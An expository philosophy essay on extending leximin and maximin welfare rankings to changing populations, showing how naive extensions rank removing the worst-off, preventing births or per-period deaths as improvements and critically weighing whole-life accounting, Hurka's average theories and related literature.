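# Leximin with changing populations and the incentive to remove the worst-off

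## Leximin for a fixed population, and what it leaves undefined

Leximin ranks outcomes by the welfare of the people in them. It first compares the worst-off person in each outcome and ranks higher the outcome in which that person fares better. If the worst-off fare equally well, it compares the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. The name is short for "lexicographic maximin", because the procedure resembles alphabetical ordering, where the first letter that differs determines the order of two words. Economists and philosophers use leximin to make precise the idea that the claims of the badly off come first.

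Leximin is defined only for outcomes with the same number of people, but many real choices affect how many people there will be. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, mention spending on prenatal care and the design of aid packages for poor countries, both of which can change who is born and how many. Applying leximin to such choices requires extending its definition, which raises the question of whether leaving out the worst-off person can make an outcome better.

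### Welfare as a list of numbers

Lifetime welfare is a single number that measures how good a person's whole life is for that person. A miserable year lowers the number, but the rest of the life counts too. Zero is the neutral level, which Blackorby and colleagues set at a life exactly as good for the person as a life without any experiences. A life is worth living as a whole if its lifetime welfare is above zero, and not if it is below.

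In this framework, an outcome is a complete history of the world, and its ranking depends only on the lifetime welfare numbers of everyone who ever lives in it. This is a substantive assumption, known as welfarism. Rights, promises and how an outcome came about have no weight of their own.

Suppose there are three people, Ana, Ben and Cy, with lifetime welfare 2, 6 and 10. All three have lives worth living. We write this outcome as the list (2, 6, 10).

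### Maximin and leximin

Maximin is the simpler rule from which leximin grew. To state both, sort each list from lowest to highest and write $x_{(1)}$ for the lowest number in list $x$, $x_{(2)}$ for the second lowest, and so on. For two lists $x$ and $y$ of the same length:

- Under maximin, $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if and only if $x_{(1)} \geq y_{(1)}$.
- Under leximin, $x$ is better than $y$ if and only if there is a position $r$ with $x_{(r)} > y_{(r)}$ and $x_{(s)} = y_{(s)}$ for every $s < r$. The two are equally good if and only if the sorted lists are identical.

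Suppose a policy would lower Ben from 6 to 3 and do nothing for anybody else. The choice is between (2, 6, 10) and (2, 3, 10). Under maximin the two outcomes tie because the lowest number is 2 in both, so the harm to Ben makes no difference. Under leximin the lowest numbers also tie, but the second-lowest are 6 and 3, so the outcome without the policy is better.

When two lists have different lowest numbers, maximin and leximin rank them the same way, and both can accept large losses in total welfare for a small gain to the worst-off. Both rank (3, 3, 3) above (2, 6, 10), although total welfare is 9 in the first list and 18 in the second.

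Unlike maximin, leximin is also discontinuous. It ranks (2, 6, 10) above (2, 3, 10), but raising the 2 in the second list to 2.001 reverses the ranking. Any improvement for the worst-off person, however small, outweighs Ben's loss of 3.

Leximin depends only on the order of the welfare numbers, so applying the same increasing function to all of them leaves the ranking unchanged. The location of zero therefore doesn't matter while the population is fixed, and people who disagree about which lives are neutral can still agree on every leximin ranking. Once the choice is about adding people, that disagreement can affect the ranking.

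### Why people hold leximin

The usual starting point is the difference principle from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), under which inequalities must benefit the less fortunate. In *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, Mongin and Pivato (2021) present the economists' reading of the principle, which ranks allocations of resources by maximin. Rawls was writing about resources, so the welfare version is an adaptation of his principle. Amartya Sen proposed the lexicographic refinement and later derived it from axioms in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*.

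Leximin can also be defended more directly by appeal to cases. Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Satisfy the Principles*, borrows one from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station with a crushed hand, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing Jones now means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should not wait, however many millions are watching. Many people agree, and leximin gives the same verdict, because no number of small losses to people who are better off can outweigh Jones's gain. But the case only supports giving priority to the worst-off person when that person gains a great deal and everyone else loses very little. Leximin gives the same priority when the gain is tiny and the losses are huge.

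The formal case rests on three axioms. Here $x \succ y$ means that $x$ is better than $y$, $x \sim y$ means that they are equally good, and $x \succsim y$ means that $x$ is at least as good as $y$.

- Anonymity: if $x$ is a reordering of $y$, then $x \sim y$. It makes no difference whether Ana or Cy is the one with welfare 2.
- Strong Pareto: if $x_i \geq y_i$ for every person $i$, and $x_j > y_j$ for at least one person $j$, then $x \succ y$. An improvement for someone at no cost to anyone is an improvement.
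- Hammond equity: if $y_i < x_i < x_j < y_j$ for two people $i$ and $j$, and everyone else has the same welfare in $x$ and $y$, then $x \succsim y$. Raising the worse-off of two people and lowering the better-off, without reversing their order, never makes things worse.

The economist Peter Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only rule that satisfies all three. *A characterization of maximin* (Bosmans and Ooghe 2013) proves a parallel result about maximin, modeled on Hammond's theorem.

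Hammond equity and strong Pareto together can rank a small gain for the worst-off person above large losses for everyone else. From (1, 100, 100), moving the first two people to 2 and 3 gives (2, 3, 100), which is no worse by Hammond equity. Moving the first and third people to 2.5 and 3 then gives (2.5, 3, 3), which is again no worse by Hammond equity. By strong Pareto, (3, 3, 3) is better than (2.5, 3, 3), so it is also better than (1, 100, 100). The same kind of chain works for any number of people at 100.

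The case for leximin depends mostly on Hammond equity, which is a demanding axiom. It sets no limit on how much welfare may be lost in the transfer. Bosmans and Ooghe compare (11, 11, 1000, 1000) with (10, 100, 1000, 1000). Hammond equity favours the first list, in which one person gains 1 and another loses 89 compared with the second. An egalitarian could reject the axiom on egalitarian grounds, because several standard measures of inequality, including the Gini measure, classify the first list as more unequal. They do so because the person who was at 100 has fallen so far behind the two at 1000.

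Hammond replied that the complaint about leaks presupposes that differences in welfare are comparable between people. If we can establish only who is worse off than whom, then "gains 1, loses 89" has no meaning. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers 1977) develops this idea into a theorem. It assumes that a planner can compare levels of welfare but not gains, and that people who are indifferent between the options have no influence on the ranking. It also assumes anonymity, strong Pareto and that the ranking of two options depends only on welfare in those two. Under these assumptions, when the interests of a worse-off and a better-off person conflict, the planner must either always side with the worse-off or always side with the better-off. If the second policy is ruled out, only leximin remains. This supports leximin only if gains really can't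 be compared. But people do seem able to judge that a broken leg is a bigger loss than a missed bus, and d'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that refusing to compare gains makes the task much easier for a planner who can already compare levels.

### A route through limited sacrifices

Someone who finds Hammond equity too strong may still end up with leximin. *Population-adjusted egalitarianism* (Zuber 2018) starts from a premise that looks milder. It applies when one person is worst off and all the others are equally well off. For any given gain to the worst-off person, there is some smaller loss that each of the others may have to bear for it, no matter how many of them there are.

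The second ingredient is consistency across subgroups. If $x \succsim y$ for one group of people and $x' \succsim y'$ for another, then the combined outcome $(x, x')$ is at least as good as $(y, y')$, and if both groups' outcomes are strictly better, so is the combined one. Zuber adds anonymity and the condition that an outcome is better if everyone's welfare is higher. It follows that the outcome with the higher minimum welfare is always better, however much the others lose.

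The proof works by copying the population. Suppose that, in (1, 100, 100), a gain of 1.5 for a worst-off person justifies a loss of 0.5 for each better-off person. In 195 copies of this population, 195 people have welfare 1 and 390 have welfare 100. We raise one person from 1 to 2.5 and take 0.5 from each of the 390. The exchange is acceptable under the premise about limited sacrifice, and consistency lets us ignore the people it does not affect. Once we have done this for each of the 195, the 390 have each lost 97.5, and everyone has welfare 2.5. No step made things worse, so 195 copies of (2.5, 2.5, 2.5) are at least as good as 195 copies of (1, 100, 100). By consistency, the same holds for a single copy. Since (3, 3, 3) is better than (2.5, 2.5, 2.5), it is also better than (1, 100, 100).

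We still need a way to rank outcomes whose worst-off people are equally well off. Requiring that small changes in welfare cause only small changes in the ranking (continuity) leads to maximin. Zuber gets leximin by dropping continuity and strengthening consistency, so that if a person fares the same in two outcomes, their welfare level cannot affect how those outcomes are ranked.

A second version of the argument starts instead from the premise that one best-off person should accept a limited loss whenever enough worse-off people gain, even if each gains very little. It leads to the same conclusion as the first version, although its premise seems to give weight to the number of people who gain.

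The premise is weaker than Hammond equity but stronger than it sounds, because the permitted loss of 0.5 stays the same however many people bear it and however much they have already given up. Consistency then allows the planner to impose this loss repeatedly. Sakamoto finds a closely related result, which also has copying the population as a key step, and takes it as a warning that a reasonable wish to protect individuals from large sacrifices turns into absolute priority for the worse-off almost by accident. A reader who accepts the verdict about Jones but not the one on (3, 3, 3) has reason to examine the copying step closely.

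### Lists of different lengths

Everything so far compares lists of equal length, and the axioms themselves are limited to such comparisons. Anonymity compares a list with its reorderings, which have the same number of entries, so it does not apply to lists of different lengths. Strong Pareto needs a welfare number for each person in both outcomes. Hammond equity compares outcomes that differ only in the welfare of two people. Consistency combines groups, but it compares each group only with another of the same size.

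One of Zuber's technical examples is the rule that a larger population is always better than a smaller one, with maximin deciding between populations of equal size. This rule satisfies every axiom in the maximin version of the argument, and so does the opposite rule, which always prefers the smaller population. The axioms therefore determine how to rank outcomes with the same population size but leave open how to rank outcomes with different sizes.

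Anyone who applies leximin to a choice that changes the number of people has therefore added a rule, knowingly or not. There are several such extensions, and *Leximin population ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1996) derives two of them from axioms. Each extension requires further premises about adding people. For example, *Infinite-horizon critical-level leximin principles* (Kamaga, 2017) needs two in addition to anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity.

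We can test these premises against two ideas from population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. Under the mere addition principle, adding a person with a life worth living never makes an outcome worse if no one else is affected. In symbols, $(x, a) \succsim x$ for every list $x$ and every $a > 0$.

The repugnant conclusion is the claim that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Derek Parfit's standard 1984 formulation starts with a population of at least ten billion.

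Mere addition leads towards the repugnant conclusion by steps that each look harmless. The encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) describes a process that adds people whose lives are worth living but worse than the rest, then equalizes everyone's welfare at slightly above the new average. Repeating this eventually produces a vast population with very low positive welfare. With leximin, one round is enough. Suppose one person at 0.1 is added to a billion people at 100, which by mere addition is no worse. Leximin ranks the same billion and one people all at 0.2 above that, because the minimum is higher. So a billion and one people at 0.2 are better than a billion people at 100.

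Defenders of leximin must therefore either accept this result or give up mere addition. Blackorby and colleagues, who are not defending leximin, find the repugnant conclusion unacceptable and reject a slightly stronger form of mere addition to avoid it. But *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021) says that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, though its 29 signatories disagreed about why.

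In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Cy have welfare 2, 6 and 10. Suppose that in a second world Ana does not exist, and Ben and Cy live exactly the same lives, so neither is better or worse off. Is the second world, (6, 10), better than the first, (2, 6, 10)?

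## How removing the worst-off raises the minimum

Leximin for a fixed population can't compare these two worlds. The simplest way to extend it is to compare the worst-off person in each world and ignore the difference in population size. The worst-off person is Ana, at 2, in the first world and Ben, at 6, in the second. The second world therefore ranks as better, although neither Ben nor Cy gains anything from Ana's absence.

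### Maximin for populations of any size

Bossert (1990), in *Maximin welfare orderings with variable population size*, derives a rule of this kind from several standard fixed-population axioms and one further axiom about adding a single person to a society. For any two lists $x$ and $y$ with at least one person in each:

- Under Bossert's maximin, $x \succsim y$ if and only if $x_{(1)} \geq y_{(1)}$.

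Leximin for changing populations uses the same formula as for a fixed population, but the lists of welfare levels can differ in length. With a fixed population, the minimum rises only if the worst-off become better off. If the population can change, removing the worst-off person also raises it.

In our example there are two such steps:

1. Removing Ana turns (2, 6, 10) into (6, 10), and the minimum rises from 2 to 6.
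2. Removing Ben turns (6, 10) into (10), and the minimum rises from 6 to 10.

Each step counts as an improvement, so (10) is better than (2, 6, 10), although Cy's life is the same throughout. If ten billion people all had different levels of welfare, we could keep removing the worst-off person until only the best-off was left, and every removal would count as an improvement.

Removing a number from a list can never lower its minimum. So under Bossert's maximin, removing a person never makes an outcome worse, as long as somebody is left. For the same reason, adding a person never makes an outcome better, however good the added life is.

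If there is a best possible life, a world containing one person who lives it is at the top of the ranking. A world of a billion people who all live it would tie with that one, so a large population does not in itself lower a world's rank. But resources are usually limited, which makes it easier to raise a small population to a high level of welfare. In *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997) study the case in which a planner divides a fixed resource equally and chooses how many people there will be. They note that average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare, recommends a population of one, whatever the amount of the resource. When everyone has the same share, average and minimum welfare are equal, so Bossert's maximin also recommends a population of one.

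If the current generation already exists, the planner can choose only the size of the next one. Zuber models this choice with a resource that can regrow between generations and technology that can improve. Suppose each member of the current generation could consume 10 units by using up the whole resource, and anything left over is worth twice as much to the next generation. If the next generation is as large as the current one, the most that everyone can consume equally is about 6.7 units. This rises to 8 if the next generation is half as large, and to 10 if there is no next generation. Under maximin that gives no value to population size, the best choice in this model is to have no next generation, however fast productivity grows. Average utilitarianism can recommend having children here, because with fast enough growth the next generation is rich enough to raise the average.

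Average utilitarianism isn't much better at ruling out removals. The average rises from 6 in (2, 6, 10) to 8 in (6, 10) and 10 in (10), so the theory also approves removing the person at 2 and then the person at 6. Any rule that ranks outcomes by a typical or lowest level, and gives no weight to how many people are at that level, can approve such removals.

### Naive leximin and ties

Naive leximin extends the comparison to the higher positions. Let $k$ be the number of people in the shorter of two lists, $x$ and $y$. Then $x$ is better than $y$ if there is a position $r \leq k$ with $x_{(r)} > y_{(r)}$ and $x_{(s)} = y_{(s)}$ for every $s < r$. The rule assigns no values to the people missing from the shorter list.

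Under naive leximin, both steps in the example count as improvements because each raises the minimum. Naive leximin differs from maximin when the lowest positions tie. Suppose three people have welfare (1, 1, 9), and removing one of the two worst-off leaves (1, 9). Maximin ranks the two populations equally because the minimum is still 1, and it would rise only if both were removed. Under naive leximin, the second-lowest position breaks the tie. It is 9 in the smaller population and 1 in the larger one, so removing just one person counts as an improvement.

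The people removed don't even have to be among the worst-off. Here is how the two rules rank the removal of each person from (2, 6, 10):

| Person removed | Remaining list | Bossert's maximin | Naive leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (6, 10) | better | better |
| Ben | (2, 10) | equally good | better |
| Cy | (2, 6) | equally good | no verdict |

When Ben is removed, Cy moves down into second place, so 10 replaces 6 there. The same thing happens whenever we remove somebody who is worse off than the best-off person. Everyone ranked above that person moves down one place, so the smaller world has the higher value at the first position where the lists differ. Leximin was meant to improve on maximin by taking people like Ben into account, but when it is applied across population sizes, it counts Ben's absence as an improvement.

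Removing Cy is harder to classify, because (2, 6) and (2, 6, 10) agree on both of the positions they share. Treating such lists as equally good leads to a contradiction. If (2, 6) were exactly as good as both (2, 6, 10) and (2, 6, 7), those two would have to be equally good, but leximin ranks (2, 6, 10) above (2, 6, 7).

If the longer list always ranks higher in a tie, (−5, −5) is better than (−5), so adding a second wretched life is an improvement. If the shorter list always ranks higher instead, every addition makes the world worse, even adding someone whose life is better than everyone else's. In *Price-Independent Welfare Prescriptions and Population Size*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997) call this position strongly anti-natalist and regard it as ethically unsatisfactory.

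A better tie-breaker fills the empty places at the top of the shorter list. Zuber fills them with the welfare of that list's best-off person, or with 0 if that person is below 0. Removing Cy from (2, 6, 10) then makes things worse, because (2, 6) becomes (2, 6, 6). Two people at 5 are as good as three people at 5. (−5) becomes (−5, 0), which is better than (−5, −5). Another option is to put 0 in every empty place, which makes three people at 5 better than two.

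Neither option helps Ana or Ben, because the added numbers come after everyone in the shorter list and the comparison ends before reaching them. A stand-in could protect Ana only if it were sorted among the real people, as it is in critical-level leximin.

### Adding people with lives below the neutral level

Under Bossert's maximin, removing people can easily make an outcome better, yet adding miserable people often makes it no worse. The minimum of (−5, 10) is −5, and it stays at −5 whether one more person or a billion more are added at that level. Zuber points out that this violates the negative mere addition principle, which holds that adding a person whose life is below the neutral level, with no effect on anyone else, always makes an outcome worse.

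This indifference and the incentive to remove Ana both arise because, under maximin, a person's presence affects the ranking only if nobody else is as badly off. Ana's life is worth living, but it sets the minimum, so maximin ranks the outcome without her higher. Adding the billion people at −5 doesn't change the ranking, even though their lives are terrible, because somebody else has already set the minimum.

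Naive leximin does better here. It ranks (−5, 10) above (−5, −5, 10) because adding a second person at −5 lowers the second position from 10 to −5. With Zuber's tie-breaker, it also ranks (−5) above (−5, −5), and Zuber's leximin satisfies the negative mere addition principle in general. But the number of miserable people still matters far less than how miserable the worst-off person is. In a world where everyone else is happy, the rule favours adding a million people at −4.9 over adding one person at −5.

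Maximin does avoid one fault of some other theories. Zuber proves that, if nobody else is affected, adding people with lives below the neutral level is never better under maximin than adding people with lives above it.

### The empty population

The stepwise argument stopped at (10), but we could also remove Cy. That leaves an empty list, which has no lowest number.

Mathematicians usually set the minimum of an empty list at plus infinity. They do this because the minimum of two groups combined should be the lower of their separate minima, which holds when one group is empty only if that group's minimum is higher than any number. But the convention is disastrous as a rule for ranking worlds. It ranks a world without people above every world with people, even one in which everybody has the best possible life, so removing the last person counts as the greatest improvement of all.

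Economists have mostly used definitions that keep the problem from arising. Zuber allows only positive whole numbers as population sizes, which excludes a population of zero. In *Price-Independent Welfare Prescriptions*, Blackorby and colleagues leave open whether the alternatives include one in which nobody is alive, since their results hold either way.

But excluding the empty population isn't always reasonable. In their work on dividing a resource, Blackorby and colleagues argue that having nobody alive may be best when the resource is very small, so they include the empty population and set its consumption per person to 0. This number is only a placeholder, because their rankings depend on population size separately and can place the empty population anywhere. For consistency, they require that if having nobody is among the best choices for some amount of the resource, it is the only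 best choice for every smaller amount.

Maximin ignores population size, so the number we assign to the empty world determines its rank. Minus infinity would rank it below a world whose only inhabitant suffers from birth to death. Zero, the neutral level, is more plausible. In the resource problem, it leads to one person if there is enough for a life above the neutral level and to nobody if there isn't, which satisfies the consistency condition. However, it also ranks the empty world above one in which a billion people are at 50 and one person is at −1, although the rule ranks removing only the person at −1 higher still.

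In *Future Generations*, Arrhenius (2000) objects to a similar result of Christoph Fehige's view. On Fehige's view, a frustrated desire makes a life worse, but a satisfied desire is no better than having no desire. Almost every excellent life contains at least one frustrated desire, so an empty world can be better than a world full of excellent lives. Maximin with the plus-infinity convention goes further and ranks the empty world above even a world of perfect lives.

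### Can we accept the ranking?

The problem remains even if we exclude the empty population. Zuber objects that, under Bossert's maximin, any population is worse than a single person whose welfare is higher than that of the population's worst-off member. Suppose ten billion people have welfare 100 and one person has welfare 10. Maximin ranks this world below one containing only a single person with welfare 10.1. Zuber makes the same objection to a corresponding version of leximin, which he credits to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius.

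Subramanian (2023), in *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two "Despotic" Conclusions in Population Ethics*, describes a related result about adding people, the "Despotism of the Worst-Off". Suppose we can add either one person or a large group in which everyone has very high welfare except one member, who is slightly worse off than the single person would have been. If we judge each addition by its worst-off member, we must add the single person. Under Bossert's maximin, this doesn't follow when an existing person is worse off than all the newcomers, because both choices then leave the minimum unchanged. Naive leximin would usually still favour the single person, because it then compares the next-worst positions.

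Some people who favour strict leximin accept these results because they see the rule as putting quality before quantity. They think this justifies violating mere addition, which they sometimes call the birth paradox. But "quality before quantity" doesn't describe the comparison with ten billion people very well. Nearly everybody in the larger world has about ten times the welfare of the person at 10.1, and the smaller world has higher quality only at the very bottom.

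Defenders also appeal to the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that we should be in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. The slogan doesn't support naive leximin. Ana's life is worth living, so the slogan implies that we should be neutral about her existence, whereas naive leximin counts it as bad.

Another argument is that welfare belongs to individuals and cannot be added up across them, so no total shrinks when Ana is missing. This is a reason to reject total utilitarianism, but it gives us no reason to think that the world without her is better. If we take seriously that lives are separate, we should ask who benefits from her absence, and the answer seems to be nobody.

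The most serious defence of naive leximin is that every alternative also has unwelcome implications. Anyone who keeps leximin must either accept something like the repugnant conclusion or give up mere addition, which means saying that adding a person with a life worth living sometimes makes the world worse. But naive leximin implies that adding anyone worse off than the best-off makes the world worse, and we don't have to go that far.

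Could we keep leximin for equal numbers and repair only the unwanted cases? One proposal is to cross out welfare levels that appear in both lists before comparing them. From (2, 6, 10) and (6, 10) we cross out 6 and 10, which leaves Ana's 2 against an empty place. If an empty place counts as 0, the world with Ana is better. Unfortunately, the proposal produces a cycle:

- (2) is better than (1, 3, 3), because nothing cancels and 2 is more than 1.
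- (1, 3, 3) is better than (3), because one 3 cancels and the remaining 1 and 3 are both above 0.
- (3) is better than (2).

Whichever of the three worlds we choose, another is better. We could instead compare lives above the neutral level from the top down, so that the comparison reaches Ana's place last and her life counts in favour of the larger world. But then (1, 10) is better than (9, 9), so this rule no longer gives the worse-off the priority that made leximin attractive.

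Another defence of leximin is that we can rarely identify the worst-off person in the world, so in practice a planner who follows it would choose broad policies that help many badly off people. This is plausible when the number of people is fixed, but when it can change, reducing births in the poorest regions is also a broad policy that doesn't require identifying anyone. It can raise the lower end of the distribution without making any poor person better off.

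### From "better" to "may"

Even if a world without Ana were better, it wouldn't follow that anyone may bring it about. Leximin only ranks outcomes, and we need a further premise to conclude anything about what people may do. One such premise is act consequentialism, on which an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Someone who rejects it can say that the world without Ana is better and that her parents are still free to have her.

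Arrhenius makes this distinction in reply to Fehige, who holds that no world can be better than an empty one and that anyone who denies this must accept obligations to procreate. Arrhenius answers that we can think a world of very satisfied people better than an empty one without thinking that anyone has a duty to create them. Even a consequentialist can avoid the duty by giving weight to other values, such as the autonomy of parents. Likewise, if adding a person with an unfulfilled desire makes the world worse, it doesn't follow that creating that person is wrong.

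This makes the ranking less alarming but, I think, no more plausible. Most people who reject act consequentialism still think that we have some reason to bring about better outcomes. If (6, 10) is better than (2, 6, 10), they have some reason to prevent Ana's existence, and they need a right or a prohibition to outweigh it. It seems more natural to say that there is no such reason, since her life would be worth living and wouldn't make Ben or Cy worse off.

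The ranking also doesn't specify which acts would lead to the higher-ranked world. In (6, 10), Ana never exists. If she is already alive, killing her doesn't produce (6, 10), because her shortened life stays on the list.

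## Ending a life and preventing one

Suppose Ana is alive and has so far had 1.5 of the 2 units of welfare that her life will contain. If someone kills her painlessly now, the three people who ever live will have lifetime welfare of 1.5, 6 and 10 instead of 2, 6 and 10. The minimum is lower, so maximin and leximin both rank the killing as worse. Both outcomes contain the same three people, so this is a fixed-population comparison. Strong Pareto alone implies the same ranking, because Ana loses 0.5 and nobody gains.

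### Whole lives and single years

The first repair to naive leximin is to count everyone who ever lives, so that killing someone shortens a life but leaves the number of people unchanged. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, insist on this for population rules of every kind. They warn that the same rules, applied to a single period, may recommend killing people whose lives are worth living.

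To see how, suppose lifetime welfare is the sum of welfare in each year, and Ana's remaining 0.5 would come at 0.1 a year for five years. Ben and Cy will have 0.2 and 0.3 in each of those years. If we look only at next year, we compare (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) with Ana alive to (0.2, 0.3) with Ana dead. The minimum rises from 0.1 to 0.2, so her death counts as an improvement. The stepwise removal argument now applies to living people, since Ben's death would then raise the minimum from 0.2 to 0.3.

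Recording lifetime welfare doesn't help if the list covers only the people alive next year. Ana drops off the list when she dies, so it goes from (2, 6, 10) to (6, 10) and the minimum still rises.

Tarsney, Geruso and Spears point out in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (2023) that macroeconomists and climate economists often use average utility or consumption in each period, partly because it is easier to compute. A statistic that tracks the worst-off person now alive has the same weakness as next year's list, because that person's death can improve it.

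### Hurka's averages

Philosophers had a very similar argument about average utilitarianism, which several critics said requires killing people who are less happy than average. Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, replied that the name covers several theories and that the objection applies only to some of them. An average utilitarian has to combine happiness across people and across times, and the order affects the result.

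The theory that Hurka labels A1 adds up the happiness in each life and then averages across all the lives in history. A2 averages across the people alive at each moment and then adds up the moments. Suppose almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year, on a scale where the best we do today is 10, and one man enjoys 900. A2 requires killing him, because he would lower the average at every moment he remained alive. A1 gives no reason to kill him, because his life would still count in the average and would contain less happiness.

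Maximin also has a whole-life version and a per-period version. The whole-life version adds up each person's welfare over their life and then takes the lowest total, which falls from 2 to 1.5 if someone kills Ana. The per-period version takes the lowest welfare among the living in each year and then adds up these minimums. Over the next five years, that sum is 0.5 if Ana lives and 1 if she dies.

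Counting whole lives isn't quite enough, though. Hurka's A3 takes the average happiness per moment within each life and then averages across lives. Suppose someone has enjoyed 1,000 units in every year so far and will enjoy 900 in every year to come. Under A3, it would be better to kill this person now, because the remaining years, though very happy, would lower the life's average. A leximin planner who scored each life by its average year would face the same problem, so leximin's measure of lifetime welfare has to rise with every additional stretch of life that is good for the person.

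*Climate change and optimum population* (Greaves 2017) calls A2 "instantaneous averagism". Suppose there are always people at each level of momentary well-being from 100 to 110, each person stays at one level throughout life, and even a life at 100 goes extremely well. A2 implies that it would be better if everyone below 110 died as soon as possible. Per-period maximin has the same implication. Greaves objects that this violates strong Pareto, since the victims lose and nobody else gains. Strong Pareto is one of the three axioms in Hammond's theorem, so someone who applies leximin year by year gives up part of the argument for it.

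Hurka later suggested a different defence in "Value and Population Size" (1983), arguing that population principles need separate constraints, including one against taking the lives of existing people. *Killing and Average Utility* (2010) quotes this reply and argues that it misidentifies the problem. A constraint would forbid us to kill below-average people, but their deaths would still count as improvements, so we ought to hope that something like lightning kills them. On the whole-life view, Ana's death makes things worse whether a murderer or a storm causes it.

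The same piece considers killing someone and creating a slightly happier person instead. If someone kills Ana and creates a person with lifetime welfare 3, the list becomes (1.5, 3, 6, 10), and the minimum still falls. On a per-period count, this could be a gain, because the new person takes Ana's place.

But *Killing and Average Utility* allows that replacement might be acceptable for chickens and other beings without a lasting identity. Whole-life accounting protects a being only if its future belongs to the same life as its past. Otherwise, killing the being tonight is closer to preventing tomorrow's being from existing. When a commenter asked about intermediate cases, the post's author leaned towards a gradual scale.

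### Early death, and lives assigned to dates

Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, calls the objection about killing "Early Death" and states it without mentioning killing. If a person's momentary well-being will stay below the population average, then on the average view her immediate death makes things better. Grill again answers by averaging over whole lives, because an early death usually lowers lifetime welfare. There are also reasons to prefer lifetime welfare that are unrelated to killing. It is hard to say when a friendship or an accomplishment benefits someone, and the order of good and bad periods may affect how good a life is.

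Grill's own theory divides the population by date, takes the average lifetime welfare for each date and adds up the averages. The theory therefore has to specify which date a life belongs to, and most of the obvious answers bring Early Death back. Suppose one person lives to 80 with lifetime welfare 90, and another will either live to 80 with lifetime welfare 50 or die at 70 with 48. If each life counts in every year in which the person is alive, the early death comes out better by 130 units, because the worse life lowers the average for ten fewer years. Adding up yearly minimums instead of averages also favours the early death, with a total of 4,260 rather than 4,000.

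Assigning each life to its year of death also fails, since an earlier death moves the life into a different group. Grill chooses the year of birth, which no later event can change.

This blocks Early Death, but Tarsney and colleagues show that it has another fault. Three people have lifetime welfare 31, 21 and 11. The first two are born in one period, and the third in the next. If the person at 21 is instead born in the later period, and everybody is worse off by 1, the average for each period rises, from 26 and 11 to 30 and 15, so Grill's theory ranks the change as an improvement. If we use minimums instead of averages, the values go from 21 and 11 to 30 and 10, and their sum rises from 32 to 40. The simplest way to avoid such results is to keep everyone who ever lives on one list.

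### Deaths that still count as improvements

Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, measures the harm of dying now as how good your life will be overall if you continue minus how good it will be if you die. For Ana the harm is 0.5. If the rest of a life would be bad, the difference is negative. If Ana has instead had 2.5 and the years ahead would contribute −0.5, dying now would leave her with 2.5 rather than 2, so leximin ranks her death as an improvement. Grill finds this intuitive in such cases, but adds that it doesn't follow that anyone should bring the death about.

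Ana's wishes affect the ranking only through her welfare number. Perhaps she wants to finish a book, or to see her daughter once more, and is willing to suffer for it. If the planner measures welfare by the balance of pleasant and unpleasant experience, leximin still ranks her death as better. Blackorby and colleagues stress that rules of this kind need a comprehensive account of well-being, and they mention those of James Griffin and L. W. Sumner. Griffin connects well-being to informed desires, and Sumner to people's own informed satisfaction with their lives. On either account, Ana's wish could make the remaining years good for her.

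That helps when her wish changes how good her life is. It doesn't help if she is mistaken about her own good but still entitled to decide, since a ranking based only on welfare gives no weight to entitlements. Leximin makes the problem worse, because if Ana is the worst-off person, a gain of 0.01 from an earlier death outweighs any amount of grief among her family, as long as they remain better off than she is.

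Whole-life accounting also does not protect people near the top of the list. Suppose that killing Cy would leave him with lifetime welfare 7 instead of 10, and that a transplant from his body would raise Ana from 2 to 2.1. Leximin ranks (2.1, 6, 7) above (2, 6, 10), so it favors killing him, just as it would favor any other loss of 3 to him for the same gain. Anyone who wants to rule this out probably does need a constraint like the one Hurka proposed.

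Maximin gives even Ana little protection once the list covers all of history. Some people who died long ago surely had worse lives than hers. If one of them had lifetime welfare 1, killing Ana changes (1, 2, 6, 10) to (1, 1.5, 6, 10). The minimum is 1 either way, so maximin ranks the two outcomes equally. Leximin still ranks the killing as worse because the second-lowest welfare level is lower.

Whole-life accounting also weakens the argument for leximin from Scanlon's example of Jones and the televised match. If Jones has had a wonderful life up to now, Jones may have higher lifetime welfare than many of the viewers even after an hour of shocks. Interrupting the match would make those viewers slightly worse off over their lives, so whole-life leximin would require letting it continue. The example supports leximin only if we look at how people are faring during the match, and leximin favored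 killing Ana under that same kind of accounting.

Whole-life accounting seems clearly better in other cases. Fleurbaey, Leroux and Ponthiere (2014), in *Compensating the dead*, describe early death as a serious disadvantage that is very hard to compensate, because we can rarely identify the victims in advance and can't give them anything afterwards. They propose encouraging people to consume more early in life. Whole-life leximin can support this kind of policy, since people who die young are often among the worst-off over their whole lives, whereas a per-period count leaves them out once they die.

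### Preventing a life

Whole-life accounting does not protect Ana if she has not yet been conceived. The choice is then between (2, 6, 10) and (6, 10), and naive leximin still ranks the world without her higher. Blackorby and colleagues explain that someone who survives an illness gains, because survival lengthens a life that exists either way, whereas someone who never exists can't gain or lose. Strong Pareto protected Ana in the earlier case by comparing her welfare in two outcomes, but here she has welfare in only one.

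Hurka's A1 has the same gap. Suppose every life so far has contained 100,000 units of happiness, on a scale where the best lives today contain 1,000. Then the climate changes so that winter disappears, and future lives will contain only 90,000. A1 requires people to stop having children and let humanity die out, because each new life would lower the average. A2 doesn't require this, because ending births would reduce the average at every future moment to zero. In both examples, the theory that protects existing people is also the one that would end births.

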